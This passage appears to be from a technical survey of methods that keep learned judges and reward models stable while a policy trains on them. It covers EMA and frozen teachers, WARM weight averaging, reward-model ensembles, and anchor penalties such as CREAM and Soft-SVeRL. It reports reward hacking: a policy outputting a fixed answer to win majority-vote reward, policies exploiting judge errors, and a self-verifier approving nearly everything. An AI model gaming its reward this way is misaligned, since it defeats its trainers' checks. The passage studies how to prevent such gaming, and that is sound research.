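Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a better-matched test of EMA against copying in *Denser ≠ Better*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 50 steps, using one of two teachers. One was an EMA with β = 0.95. The other stayed frozen for ten steps at a time and then moved 40% of the way to the student. The teachers' mean ages were almost equal, at 19 and 19.5 steps. Averaged over five benchmarks, the model scored 67.43% before training, 65.34% after training with the EMA teacher, and 71.84% after training with the stepwise teacher. This supports the view that freezing a teacher between updates can help apart from its effect on the teacher's age.

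But a frozen teacher did just as well, at 71.88%, and copying the student fully into the teacher every ten steps did only slightly better, at 72.94%. The best update speed also varied with the subject. After science training, the student with the EMA teacher scored 72.26% on science questions, against 69.46% with a frozen teacher. When Wang and colleagues trained on four subjects in turn, the EMA run collapsed during the third. The frozen teacher didn't stop its student from forgetting, and that student ended at 9.93% on tool use.

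By contrast, *VISD (2026)*, on video reasoning, found that updating the teacher with an EMA gave steadier training and a higher final reward than updating it by copying every ten steps.

Whether to update the teacher at all seems to depend partly on what it can already do. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation (2026)* aims to transfer a model's existing safety behaviour from widely used languages to others. A frozen teacher gave the best balance of safety and general ability, while an EMA teacher with β = 0.95 severely damaged both. The original model already had the behaviour the student needed, so updating the teacher put that behaviour at risk for little benefit.

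In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning (2026)*, the student had to learn new skills. A frozen teacher was stable but consistently worse than an EMA teacher, and using the current student as the teacher made training diverge. *On-Policy Self-Training (2026)* likewise found that a teacher updated at an intermediate speed worked best. Accuracy was 38.1% with the current student as teacher, 47.7% with β = 0.95 and 45.2% with β = 0.99.

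The best decay differs widely even among studies that favour an EMA. *It Takes Two (2026)* trained a model to share personal information only where appropriate. On the main measure of this, the model scored 89.04% with β = 0.99, 85.21% with β = 0.999 and 77.81% with β = 0.9999. Sometimes the way the teacher is updated hardly matters. *Preference-Based Self-Distillation (2026)* reports 64.0% on competition mathematics with a fixed teacher and 63.4% with one updated by copying every five steps.

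### A slow copy that supplies the reward

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains models on mathematics questions without using the correct answers. A slowly updated copy of the policy acts as a judge in the full sense, because its output determines a reward for reinforcement learning. For each question, the policy and the slow copy each write eight responses. The slow copy's most common final answer becomes the label, and each of the policy's responses earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

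A simpler method treats the most common answer among the policy's own responses as correct. The policy can exploit this by always giving the same answer. In one example, it worked through a problem correctly, obtained 142 and then gave 0 as its final answer. If all eight responses give 0, all eight earn full reward. With a slow copy as the judge, answering 0 earns nothing until 0 is also the slow copy's most common answer.

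Zhang and colleagues compared an EMA copy with a fixed copy. The following accuracies, in per cent, are averages of their results over four mathematics benchmarks. MATH and DAPO-14k are the sets of training questions.

| Model and training set | Labels from current policy | Labels from frozen copy | Labels from EMA copy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH | 58.6 | 58.5 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
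| Qwen3-8B, DAPO-14k | 57.9 | 58.5 | 61.3 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH | 38.8 | 39.3 | 40.6 | 39.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, DAPO-14k | 35.0 | 36.9 | 39.0 | 40.7 |

Using an EMA copy as the teacher beat using a frozen copy by 1.3 to 2.8 points. Its advantage over using the current policy looks similar in size, but the main results can leave out the collapse that occurs when the current policy is the teacher. For a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way on DAPO-14k, the published MATH500 score of 73.4% is from before the collapse, after which the score was 2.8%.

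The accuracy of the labels helps explain the ranking. On DAPO-14k with the same 4-billion-parameter model, the frozen copy's labels stayed about 25% correct throughout. The accuracy of the current policy's labels rose briefly and then fell to almost zero, while that of the EMA copy's labels rose steadily.

Labels can improve without outside answers because a majority vote is often more accurate than a single response. Training makes the policy give the most common answer more often, and the slow copy gradually does the same. This improves the labels if that answer is correct but reinforces the mistake if it is wrong.

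Zhang and colleagues also tried a method without a slow EMA copy, in which the policy answered a reworded version of each question and those answers became the labels for the original. Training was stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO-14k, where training with the slow copy remained stable. Using the slow copy doubles the number of responses the system must generate in training, but it requires no extra model in memory because the method reuses the copy that already keeps the policy close to its earlier behaviour.

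The decay rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training, so the copy follows the policy fairly quickly at first and hardly moves by the end. If the copy updates once per step, the original model still accounts for about 22% of the copy's weights after 300 steps, roughly when the DAPO-14k runs ended. Without grounding, an error the policy kept making could still come to dominate the slow copy's judgments in a longer run, especially if the decay stayed at 0.99.

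## Experiments on averaging the weights of several reward models

Developers can also average the weights of several reward models once, before the policy starts learning. The resulting judge is frozen, so it can't drift, but the policy can still exploit its flaws. Developers hope that averaging leaves fewer of them.

### How WARM turns several reward models into one

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, introduced this method for reward models. The name stands for "weight averaged reward models". They used the same set of Reddit posts as Stiennon and colleagues, but PaLM-L, a large Google language model, chose between the summaries in place of people. The reward models were much smaller PaLM models. The method has three steps:

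1. Take a pretrained language model that can already write summaries and add an output layer that produces a score. Train this layer alone first, so that every reward model starts with the same one.
2. Fine-tune several copies on the preferences. Each copy sees the data in a different order, and the copies use slightly different learning rates and dropout rates (the share of the network that training switches off at random). Some copies can also start from a slightly earlier version of the summary writer.
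3. Average the weights of the finished copies and use the result as the judge.

Ramé and colleagues trained ten reward models in this way. They ranked the ten by accuracy on 92,000 comparisons between summaries from other models, then averaged the weights of the best two, the best six or all ten. Some of the summaries came from policies already trained with reinforcement learning, so the ranking favoured reward models that were accurate on the kind of output a trained policy produces. A developer without such comparisons couldn't choose as well which models to average.

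### Why the average of two networks can work

Averaging the weights of two good networks can easily produce a useless one. Suppose two judges each have two internal units. In the first judge, unit 1 measures how much of the post a summary covers, unit 2 measures padding, and the score is unit 1 minus unit 2. In the second judge, the units have swapped roles, and the score is unit 2 minus unit 1. Both judges compute coverage minus padding, so they give every summary the same score. But if we average their weights, each unit measures half coverage and half padding, and the weights that turn the units into a score average to 0, so the averaged judge gives every summary a score of 0.

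If both judges start from the same weights, with unit 1 measuring coverage, a short period of fine-tuning will rarely make their units swap roles. One judge might end up multiplying coverage by 1.2 and the other by 0.8, and the average of 1.0 is a sensible compromise.

The technical name for this compatibility is linear mode connectivity. For two judges with weights v₁ and v₂, Ramé and colleagues define it as

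accuracy of [(1 − λ)v₁ + λv₂] ≥ (1 − λ) × accuracy of v₁ + λ × accuracy of v₂

for every λ between 0 and 1. If the two judges pick the preferred summary 75% and 77% of the time, the judge halfway between them must be right at least 76% of the time. Pairs of their reward models met this condition on summaries from unfamiliar models. Networks trained from scratch generally don't, even when they share the same random starting weights, so the method depends on shared pretraining.

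The reward models also have to differ enough to make different errors. Ramé and colleagues tried averaging two checkpoints from a single training run, taken after 8,000 and 10,000 steps, which would have required much less compute than training several models. The gain was smaller, and they concluded that early checkpoints were too inaccurate and late ones too similar. This is the closest they came to an EMA of a reward model, but it doesn't test a slow-moving reward model, because the preferences were fixed in advance and no policy was learning from it.

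### Averaging weights and averaging scores

The older alternative is to run all the judges on each output and average their scores. With six judges, this takes six times as much memory and computation as running one.

Averaging the judges' weights gives nearly the same score as averaging their scores when the weights are close together. Suppose a judge has a single weight w and gives a summary a score of w². If two such judges have weights of 1 and 1.2, their average score is 1.22, and a judge with the average weight gives 1.21. With weights of 1 and 3, the two scores are 5 and 4. For small distances between the weights, the gap between the scores grows with the square of the distance. *Merge and Guide* (2025) similarly found that merging the weights of reward-predicting models used to steer a language model's writing gave nearly the same results as averaging their predictions, with small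 differences in both directions.

Label noise affects weight averaging and score averaging differently. Ramé and colleagues swapped the labels on 25% of the training comparisons, so that the worse summary counted as the better one. Agreement with a swapped label is mostly a sign of memorisation. The weight-averaged judge agreed with fewer of the swapped labels than the score average did, and with slightly fewer of the correct training labels too. It was slightly more accurate on summaries from unfamiliar models. In the main example, both methods were right about 71% of the time, less than one percentage point apart.

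Their explanation uses a simplified judge with two layers. The first layer detects features of a summary, and the second determines how much each one counts. Suppose one run in ten memorises a quirk, such as an odd phrase that happened to appear beside swapped labels. The quirk has strength 1 in both layers of that run and strength 0 in both layers of the other nine. Averaging the ten scores leaves the quirk with a tenth of its influence. Averaging the weights leaves a tenth of its strength in each layer, and because the layers multiply, a hundredth of its influence remains.

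In general, a feature that a run learns with probability p keeps a share p of its influence when we average scores and p² when we average weights. The exponent for weight averaging is higher in models with more layers. A feature that every run learns (p = 1) keeps all its influence under either method.

The calculation assumes that features don't overlap and that each run learns a feature completely or not at all. It also applies to good features, so if only half the runs learn a subtle one, averaging the scores keeps half its influence and averaging the weights keeps a quarter.

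### What happened when policies trained on the averaged judge

Ramé and colleagues then trained policies on the different judges and scored the resulting summaries with a control, a reward model that was larger than the judges and pretrained separately. The control was right on 80.1% of the comparisons between unfamiliar summaries, compared with about 76% for the best individual judges.

The control's scores rose at first, then fell as the policy kept training. Averaging the weights of more reward models raised the scores and delayed the fall, but didn't prevent it. Averaging the weights of two judges also gave clearly better policies than averaging their scores. The experiments included score averaging with only two judges because of the computation it requires.

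Averaging two reward models improved accuracy on unfamiliar summaries by less than one percentage point, but the effect on the policy was strikingly large. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward outputs that the judge overrates, so removing a few extreme errors may improve the policy much more than it improves average accuracy. In Sarr's toy experiment, too, a judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to the policy it would produce.

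In a second test, PaLM-L compared summaries from different policies. The policy trained on six averaged reward models performed best after 3,500 steps, beating the original summary writer in 99.8% of comparisons. It also won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained for 3,000 steps on the best single reward model. PaLM-L had also supplied the training labels, so these win rates measure how well the policy satisfied PaLM-L's preferences. If PaLM-L favors some kind of bad summary, a policy could win comparisons by producing it.

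Averaging all ten reward models delayed the decline further but didn't raise the peak win rate. Ramé and colleagues suspect that the four added models, which were the least accurate, kept the peak from rising. They also found that the penalty for moving away from the starting policy could be weaker with an averaged reward model, because the policy could move further before its summaries got worse.

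The collapse depended on how strongly the summaries were optimized for the reward model's score. When the reward model chose the best of N summaries from the starting policy, quality kept improving up to N = 1,000. Distance from the starting policy is the average of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], the quantity on which the penalty is based. Choosing the best of 1,000 summaries gives a distance of about 5.9, while the reinforcement learning runs reached distances in the hundreds. A reward model may therefore be safe for choosing among outputs but unsafe to train on for long.

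### Later comparisons and use in released models

These results are from 2024 and cover one summarization task and reward models from a single family. In most later tests, WARM also beats a single reward model, but some methods that need less compute have done better than WARM.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, averaged five reward models and used the result to train a chat model with 2 billion parameters. They compared this with methods that rescale the scores of a single reward model. One maps the lowest score so far to 0 and the highest to 1. Another, their own Preference as Reward (PAR), converts each score into the probability that the reward model would prefer the new response to one from the starting policy. The win rates below are against the starting policy and adjusted for length, and another language model, DeepSeek-V3, picked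 the winners. MT-Bench is a test of two-turn conversations.

| Source of the reward | Win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50% | 4.56 |
| One reward model | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| WARM, five reward models | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| One reward model, scores rescaled from 0 to 1 | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| One reward model, PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

WARM prevented the failure that occurred with a single reward model, but both kinds of rescaling beat WARM. Neither kind changes which of two responses to a prompt gets the higher score at a given moment, so the single reward model's rankings were good enough to train a decent policy, and the size of its scores seems to have caused much of the trouble. WARM may also help partly by making scores less extreme, though this experiment can't settle that. The comparison with a single reward model also favors WARM because the penalty for moving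 away from the starting policy was very weak. In a separate test, a stronger penalty improved the policy's win rate.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide indirect evidence in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*. They compared their own method, EPPO, which penalizes the policy for certain changes in its final layer, with several others on an 8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 chose between the responses. The table shows how often EPPO won, so a lower figure means a stronger competing method.

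| Opponent's reward | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | General instructions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 76% | 78% | 68% | 66% |
| Average score of several | 64% | 66% | 57% | 52% |
| Lowest score of several | 48% | 63% | 45% | 56% |
| WARM | 56% | 57% | 53% | 43% |

WARM held up better than the average score on all four tests. It did better than the lowest score on two tests and worse on the other two. Using the lowest score as the reward is cautious, because an output scores well only if every judge rates it highly. Developers can't take this precaution after merging the judges, because the merged judge doesn't show where they disagreed.

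At least two large developers have used averaged reward models. Meta's report on Llama 3 (2024) describes averaging models from runs with different data or settings at several stages of training, including reward modelling. Google's report on Gemma 3 (2025) lists weight-averaged reward models, trained on human feedback, among its sources of reward. Neither report compares an averaged reward model with a single one, so neither shows whether averaging helped.

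### The errors that all the judges share

Averaging reward models reduces the errors that differ between them but keeps the ones they share. If every model scores long summaries too highly, the averaged one will too, as Ramé and colleagues acknowledge. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found in *Alignment Tampering* that WARM did not stop training from amplifying a bias that was correlated with better answers in the preference data.

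Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the effect for averaged scores. Suppose each judge's error on a response is c + u, where c is the same for every judge and u is that judge's own. With J judges, the variance of the average error is

Var(c) + Var(u)/J

More judges shrink the second term but leave the first alone. If ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, and all have the same variance, the J judges reduce the variance only as much as

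J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

independent judges would. In one test, a panel of four reward models was worth about 1.5 independent ones. This implies a correlation of about 0.56, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8.

The true figure may be somewhat higher than 1.5. Afrin and Shihab had no perfect measure of quality for that test, so they measured the judges' errors against another reward model. Any noise in that model looks like an error that all four judges share.

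They also bound how far the average score can overstate the quality of the best-scoring response out of K. If v is the variance of the average error, and extreme errors are no more common than in a bell curve with that variance, the expected overstatement is at most

√(2v ln K)

plus any constant error for that prompt. For one judge choosing among 32 responses, this is 2.63 times the typical size of its error. For an unlimited panel with a correlation of 0.56 choosing among 1,024 responses, it is 2.78 times that size. More search can therefore use up everything that averaging gains. The formula covers choosing among responses, and a policy that trains on the judge can search much harder.

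The gains were modest in a test with exact answers. Five judges each scored a very weak model's 32 attempts at each of 120 school mathematics problems. Choosing attempts by the average of the five scores, instead of one judge's score, raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), to 10%. At least one attempt was correct for about 37% of the problems. More complicated ways of combining the scores were not reliably better than averaging.

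Agreement among judges doesn't reveal an error they all share. If every judge overrates padded answers by one point, their scores are the same as if padded answers really were one point better and the judges were right. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't distinguish these cases without further assumptions, so finding the error requires grounding from outside the scores.

Combining reward models that were pretrained separately helps somewhat. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) averaged the scores of groups of reward models. Groups of separately pretrained models generalized better than groups that differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat individual models. Even the separately pretrained models shared errors that policies exploited. Weight averaging can't easily combine such models, because their weights are compatible only when they share their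 pretraining. Developers who average weights save computing but give up one of the better ways to make the models' mistakes differ.

### Averaging the judges from successive rounds

WARM's reward models all learn from the same preferences, whereas Wolf and colleagues averaged judges from successive rounds of retraining.

A reward model with 7 billion parameters took the place of human annotators. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the judges had 70 million in the main runs. In each of four rounds, the policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions and the simulated human picked the better one in each pair. A new judge then trained on these preferences, and the policy trained on the judge for 6,000 steps. Most settings had eight random seeds. Wolf and colleagues varied three choices:

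| Choice | Options | Most effective |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data for the new judge | Newest round; fixed-size sample from all rounds; all rounds pooled | All rounds pooled |
| Judge that supplies the reward | Newest; average score; lowest score; average weights | Little difference with small judges |
| Policy at the start of a round | Original; latest; mixture of earlier weights | Original |

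This use of weight averaging is closer to a slow judge than WARM is, because the reward changes from round to round and averaging delays the change. By the fourth round, the newest judge makes up only a quarter of the average, and the judges being averaged are 1.5 rounds old on average. If only the newest judge has learned to penalise a new trick, the policy receives a weaker penalty for it.

The delay introduced by averaging weights had little benefit. Policies trained on the averaged weights improved a great deal between the first and fourth rounds, but policies trained on the newest judge alone improved about as much. Averaging scores gave similar results to averaging weights.

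One likely reason is that there was little drift to slow down. The simulated human labelled new data in every round, so each judge was fully grounded. In the one-number loop, a fully grounded judge settles at the truth at any speed, and slowing it only makes it take longer to get there. These experiments therefore don't show what averaging would do for judges that label their own data, where each new judge might be worse than the last.

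Incompatible weights may also have weakened the averaged judge. The models it combined had learned from quite different sets of responses, and their output layers started from random weights, whereas Ramé and colleagues prepared a common output layer to keep their models compatible. But averaging the models' scores, which doesn't require compatible weights, gave no clear gain either.

The results depended on the size of the judges. With the larger judges, which had 160 million parameters, the average and lowest scores both improved substantially, and by the fourth round they were close to the results from pooled data. Groups of judges may therefore be more useful when each judge is more capable, although Wolf and colleagues tested only two sizes, both very small by current standards.

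Pooling the preferences is another way to retain information about earlier policies, since the newest judge is trained on the old comparisons as well as the new ones. It worked best, but it also gave the fourth judge four times as much data. The fixed-size sample, which included old comparisons without increasing the total, was only slightly better than the newest data alone. Most of the benefit of pooling therefore probably came from the amount of data, and less from retaining information about earlier policies.

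No combination eliminated exploitation. With pooled data, the average scores from the judge and the simulated human got closer each round, but more slowly after the third. Within every round, the distribution of the judge's scores still moved away from the simulated human's once the policy was far enough from its starting point. Wolf and colleagues doubt that the convergence theorem for repeated retraining applies here, because a small change in the judge can change the policy a lot.

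The choice of starting policy for each round also affected the results. When each round continued from the latest policy, an early round of exploitation could do lasting damage. The policy's outputs became less varied, and its average score from the simulated human never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the judge had been retrained on new labels. Starting from a mixture of earlier weights allowed some recovery, except in the worst runs. Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable, but it meant repeating some of the training in every round.

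## Experiments on penalties that hold a judge near earlier versions

An anchor penalty restrains the online judge itself, unlike an EMA or a periodic copy, and a fixed anchor can also change what the judge converges to. Several recent systems train their judges with such a penalty, but most have no reported comparison of runs with and without it.

### Three measures of distance

The simplest charge is the squared distance between the new judge's weights and the anchor's, ‖w − a‖². Another compares the probabilities that the two judges give to each possible output z, such as "Yes" and "No", or the next word of a critique. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

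KL(new ‖ old) = Σ P_new(z) × log[ P_new(z) / P_old(z) ]

If the old judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 and the new one gives it 0.9, the divergence is 0.037. It is 0 only when the probabilities are identical.

Developers can also compare how the judges rank the same answers. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs that both judges put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Five answers form ten pairs, so two judges that disagree about two pairs have a tau of 0.6. A small change in weights usually doesn't change tau, so gradient descent can't reduce the disagreement directly. Developers can still use tau to decide how far to trust a judge's labels.

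These measures can disagree badly. Suppose a judge computes its score as

w₁ × (number of words) + w₂ × (1 if the answer contains a table, otherwise 0)

Half of all answers have 100 words and half have 300, and one in 1,000 contains a table.

| Change in the judge | Squared distance between weights | Average squared change in score | Pairs of answers whose score gap changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ rises by 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5 | 50% |
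| w₂ rises by 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.2% |

Adding 0.01 to w₁ raises the score of every long answer by two points relative to every short one, which could easily teach a policy to pad its answers. A penalty on weights is 10,000 times as large for the change in w₂, even though that change hardly matters.

KL divergence handles this better. For a small change δ in the weights, Zhang and Ba use the standard approximation

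KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

where F, the Fisher matrix, records how strongly the weights affect the output probabilities. This is a squared distance in which influential weights count for more. The price is that developers have to run the old judge on every example, whereas a penalty on weights only requires storing them.

Rankings don't depend on the scale of the scores, so if a judge doubles all its scores, tau stays at 1, even though the weights and predicted probabilities may have changed a lot. This can be an advantage when the policy is trained with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO rescales the scores within each group of responses to a prompt, so the doubling would hardly affect the policy.

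### Historical averaging

An early penalty of this type comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs). A generator makes images, a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, and the generator trains to raise the discriminator's score. The discriminator is therefore a judge that keeps changing while another model learns from it. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, proposed adding this term to the loss of each network:

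‖w − (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₜ)/t‖²

Each network pays for moving away from the average of its own past weights, so the reference moves, but more and more slowly.

The historical averaging term was meant to stop the two networks from cycling around an equilibrium. In a simple version of the problem, one player chooses x to make the product xy small and the other chooses y to make it large. Gradient descent circles around the equilibrium at x = y = 0, and with steps of 0.1 the circle widens by 0.5% per step. The average of a circular path lies near its centre, so pulling the players towards the average also pulls them towards the equilibrium. If the average is at the centre and the pull closes 5% of the distance at each step, the circle shrinks by 4.5% per step instead. Salimans and colleagues found that historical averaging reached the equilibrium of a slightly more complicated two-number game in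 which gradient descent kept circling.

Steady drift is different, because the average drifts too. Suppose the data push a weight by p at every step and the penalty removes a fraction κ of its gap to the average. The gap settles near p/κ, and the average, followed by the weight, then rises by about p/(κt) at step t. With κ = 0.1, the weight moves at about a hundredth of its original speed at step 1,000 and a thousandth at step 10,000. It never stops, but the distance it covers grows only with the logarithm of time, whereas with an EMA as the anchor it would keep a constant speed. Late in a long run, historical averaging therefore restrains the judge almost as firmly as a fixed anchor would, even when the judge should change.

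*Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (2016) describes the penalty term as a drag on gradient descent and reports that it prevents oscillations between two models with different objectives, even though an average of weights has no intuitive meaning. Later work often averaged the weights directly. In *The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training*, Yazıcı, Foo and colleagues (2018) proved that in simple games like xy, an EMA of the weights still circles the equilibrium, but the circle shrinks towards zero as the decay approaches 1. Averaging also improved image quality on several datasets.

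### ARCO: a frozen reference for the judge's wording

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARCO*, train a language model to answer questions that take several searches, such as when the university that employed a certain professor was founded. A second model judges each action. It writes three criteria for the action and scores the action from −1 to 1 on each, and the average of these scores is the reward s for that step. The judge trains on the same runs as the policy, with the loss

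(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ − R)² + λ × KL(current criteria ‖ frozen copy's criteria)

R is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. The frozen copy is the judge saved after a warm-up on criteria and scores written by GPT-5.4.

The KL term constrains the text of the criteria but not the scores. Tian and colleagues included it because the judge might otherwise reduce its loss by writing meaningless text that happened to produce convenient scores. It therefore limits drift in the reward only indirectly.

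The answer key doesn't fully determine the reward either, because it sets only the total for a run. A successful run with three actions fits the key equally well with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 or with −1, 1 and 1. The judge could drift from one split to the other without increasing either term. The finished judges do seem much less reliable on early steps. A final answer from a correct run scores higher than one from an incorrect run 82% to 87% of the time. For searches, the figure is only 58% to 65%, and guessing would give 50%.

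The full system had the highest exact-match accuracy in all six combinations of policy model and dataset. On HotpotQA, a set of two-step questions, the larger policy reached 42.8%, compared with 35.4% after warm-up alone and 41.0% for the best competing method. These scores come from the best saved version of each policy, so they could hide later instability.

The results show that the whole system works, but no ablation isolates the effect of the KL penalty. One gives the judge the same three criteria for every action (38.0% on HotpotQA), and another hides the earlier steps from it (41.6%). A third removes the written criteria (39.8%), which also disables the penalty, so it can't separate their effects.

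### EvoRubrics: a weak pull towards the base model

*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the judge's work between two models. One keeps training and writes criteria for each question, while a fixed model, DeepSeek-V3.2, checks whether each answer meets each criterion. The policy and the criteria writer are two small sets of added weights on the same base model, and both train at every step, mostly on medical questions.

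The criteria writer earns reward for criteria that separate good answers from bad, cover different topics, resemble a set prepared in advance, and help the policy revise its answers. Its loss also includes a KL penalty for diverging from the frozen base model. This penalty is probably too weak to constrain the criteria much, because its coefficient is only 0.0001. A divergence of 10 would add 0.001 to the loss, while the rewards are rescaled to a typical size of about 1.

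The ablations remove parts of the writer's reward but keep the KL penalty. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, the ablated systems earned between 29.1% and 34.5% of the available points, compared with 36.6% for the full system. Training on the prepared criteria alone gave 27.8%. DeepSeek-V3.2 graded both the training answers and these tests, so some of the improvement could come from exploiting its preferences, and each figure comes from one run.

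Ding and colleagues also tested a version without the prepared criteria, which gives indirect evidence about the anchor to the base model. They changed only the writer's reward, so the anchor presumably remained.

| Policy | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 22.5% | 56.0% | 47.8% |
| Full system | 36.6% | 60.5% | 53.9% |
| No prepared criteria | 34.0% | 41.7% | 34.5% |

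RaR-Medicine is a second medical test, and FollowBench measures how well a model follows detailed instructions. Without the prepared criteria, the policy still improved on questions like those it trained on but scored well below the base model on the other two tests. Ding and colleagues also found that the criteria writer had drifted towards safety, a prominent theme in the medical data. A KL penalty of this strength evidently could not replace outside evidence.

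### CREAM: agreement with the previous judge

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, studied a model that judges its own answers, with no separate reward model. The score of a response is

r(x, y) = log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

where π is the current model and π₀ the original one. The model therefore prefers responses that training has already made more likely. In each round it writes five responses to every prompt, ranks them by this score, and trains to prefer the best to the worst. A mistaken preference can easily reinforce itself.

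CREAM also ranks the responses with the model from the previous round. It converts the average tau for all prompts into an agreement rate C = (τ + 1)/2, the share of pairs that both models put in the same order. The training loss is then

C × loss(best above worst) + (1 − C) × loss(worst above best)

If C is 1, the model can always reduce its loss by preferring the best response more strongly. If C is 0.8, the loss is lowest when the model gives the best response an 80% chance of being better. The method uses disagreement between the new judge and the old one as a reason to be less confident, rather than pulling the new judge towards the old one. The reference moves forward every round.

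Wang and colleagues ran several comparisons, including one with a fixed anchor, which adds a penalty that grows with the gap between π/π₀ for the preferred response and π/π₀ for the other. The original model gives every response a score of 0 under the scoring formula, so this penalty pulls the judge back towards giving all responses the same score. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of science, common-sense and mathematics questions after two rounds of self-judging.

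| Training method | Reference | Llama 3 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-judging | none | 80.2% | 49.4% |
| Ordinary self-judging | none | 80.7% | 40.1% |
| Charge on preference gaps | original model, frozen | 81.8% | 48.1% |
| Softened labels, C chosen by search | none | 81.3% | 50.0% |
| Softened labels, C measured (CREAM) | previous model, moving | 83.4% | 50.5% |
| Labels from outside sources | none | 82.1% | 59.4% |

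Adding a penalty with a fixed anchor raised accuracy by 1.1 points on Llama 3 and 8.0 points on Llama 2. The experiment directly compared training with and without an anchor, but the same model served as both policy and judge. Because the penalty restrains both, the improvement may come as much from a steadier policy as from a steadier judge.

Comparing CREAM with a version that uses a constant C shows how much measuring agreement helps. It added 2.1 points on Llama 3 but only 0.6 on Llama 2, the weaker model, where softening the labels by a constant amount had already added 9.9.

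Agreement between successive judges doesn't reveal the errors they share, as is also true of groups of reward models. CREAM's agreement rate rose from 0.73 to 0.92 between the last two rounds, yet its accuracy at ranking pairs of answers was at most 70%. Successive judges were probably repeating many of the same mistakes, and their high agreement made the training labels more confident. Comparing against an outside reward model instead of the previous model raised Llama 2's average after one round of self-judging from 48.8% to 50.2%, but made no real difference on Llama 3. Taking the labels themselves from outside sources helped Llama 2 far more.

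### Soft-SVeRL: labelled examples and a charge for approval

Developers can also preserve earlier judgments by keeping them in the judge's training data. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) uses one 7-billion-parameter model as both policy and verifier. If a prompt asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel", the verifier checks each requirement separately, and the reward depends on the share it finds satisfied.

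Because the two roles share weights, the model can increase its reward either by writing better answers or by approving more of them. Without protection, accuracy on IFEval, a test of instruction following that simple programs can grade, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. Dash and colleagues attribute this to a collapse in which the verifier says "Yes" to nearly everything. They trained the model to increase

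policy reward + λᵥ × (verifier accuracy) − λₚ × (approval of items in failed answers)

The accuracy term uses examples with known labels. Some runs also use replayed examples, which are recent answers that the verifier itself has labelled. The verifier votes several times on each requirement. An item joins the replay data as a pass if at least 75% of the votes are "Yes" and as a fail if at most 37.5% are. The system discards the rest.

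The last term, which does not use an earlier judge as its reference, lowers approval whenever an answer fails overall but some requirement received a "Yes" vote. Some of those votes are correct, since an answer can mention Paris as required and still fail for having too many bullet points. A strong penalty can therefore teach the verifier to reject good work.

| Version, after 100 steps | IFEval accuracy |
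|---|---|
| Labelled examples, 3 votes, λₚ = 0.5 | 74.8% |
| Labelled examples, 3 votes, λₚ = 0.1 | 75.6% |
| The same, plus replayed examples | 76.3% |
| The same, with 8 votes | 77.0% |

The weaker penalty did better, but no version sets λₚ to 0, so the table doesn't show whether the penalty helped. Adding replay gained 0.7 points, or about four of the test's 541 prompts. The runs ended at step 100, so they show that the model could improve with these protections, but not that it would have avoided the collapse seen in the unprotected run by step 400.

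In a rough comparison, accuracy after 200 steps was 73.8% with the starting model as a separate verifier and 82.4% with GPT-OSS-20B, a larger outside model. The protected self-verifier led to higher accuracy than the starting model did, but using a stronger verifier helped much more than stabilising the self-verifier.

### Persistent negatives: old outputs in the judge's training set

Ma and colleagues trained a judge to tell a teacher's responses from a policy's, but it can lose the ability to detect faults that the latest policy no longer shows. To counter this, they keep a pool of the 4,096 most recent comparisons, each with its prompt, the teacher's response and the policy's response at the time. Half of every batch for the judge comes from this pool and half from the current policy. The policy trains only on fresh responses.

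This slows the reward without averaging any weights. In the earlier example, the policy moved from giving answer A 20% of the time to an even split, and A's advantage in the ideal judge's score fell at once from 2.77 to 1.39. If half the comparisons still come from the old policy, the judge sees A in 35% of the policy's responses, and the advantage falls only to

log[ (0.8/0.35) / (0.2/0.65) ] ≈ 2.01

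It reaches 1.39 when the pool no longer contains responses from the old policy. Ma and colleagues show that such a pool makes the estimated reward more accurate on average if it reduces variance by more than the squared bias it adds.

One experiment compared the pool with training on fresh comparisons only, keeping the batch size and number of judge updates the same. It used two policies, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, each trained with three random seeds. Three other language models scored the policies' answers to four sets of prompts against reference answers, on a scale where 50 means equal quality. The pool raised the average score by 1.0 to 2.0 points, depending on the policy and the scoring model. For example, one policy's average rose from 48.7 to 49.9. The pool scored higher in all 24 combinations of policy, scorer and prompt set, although these overlap too much to count as independent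 tests.

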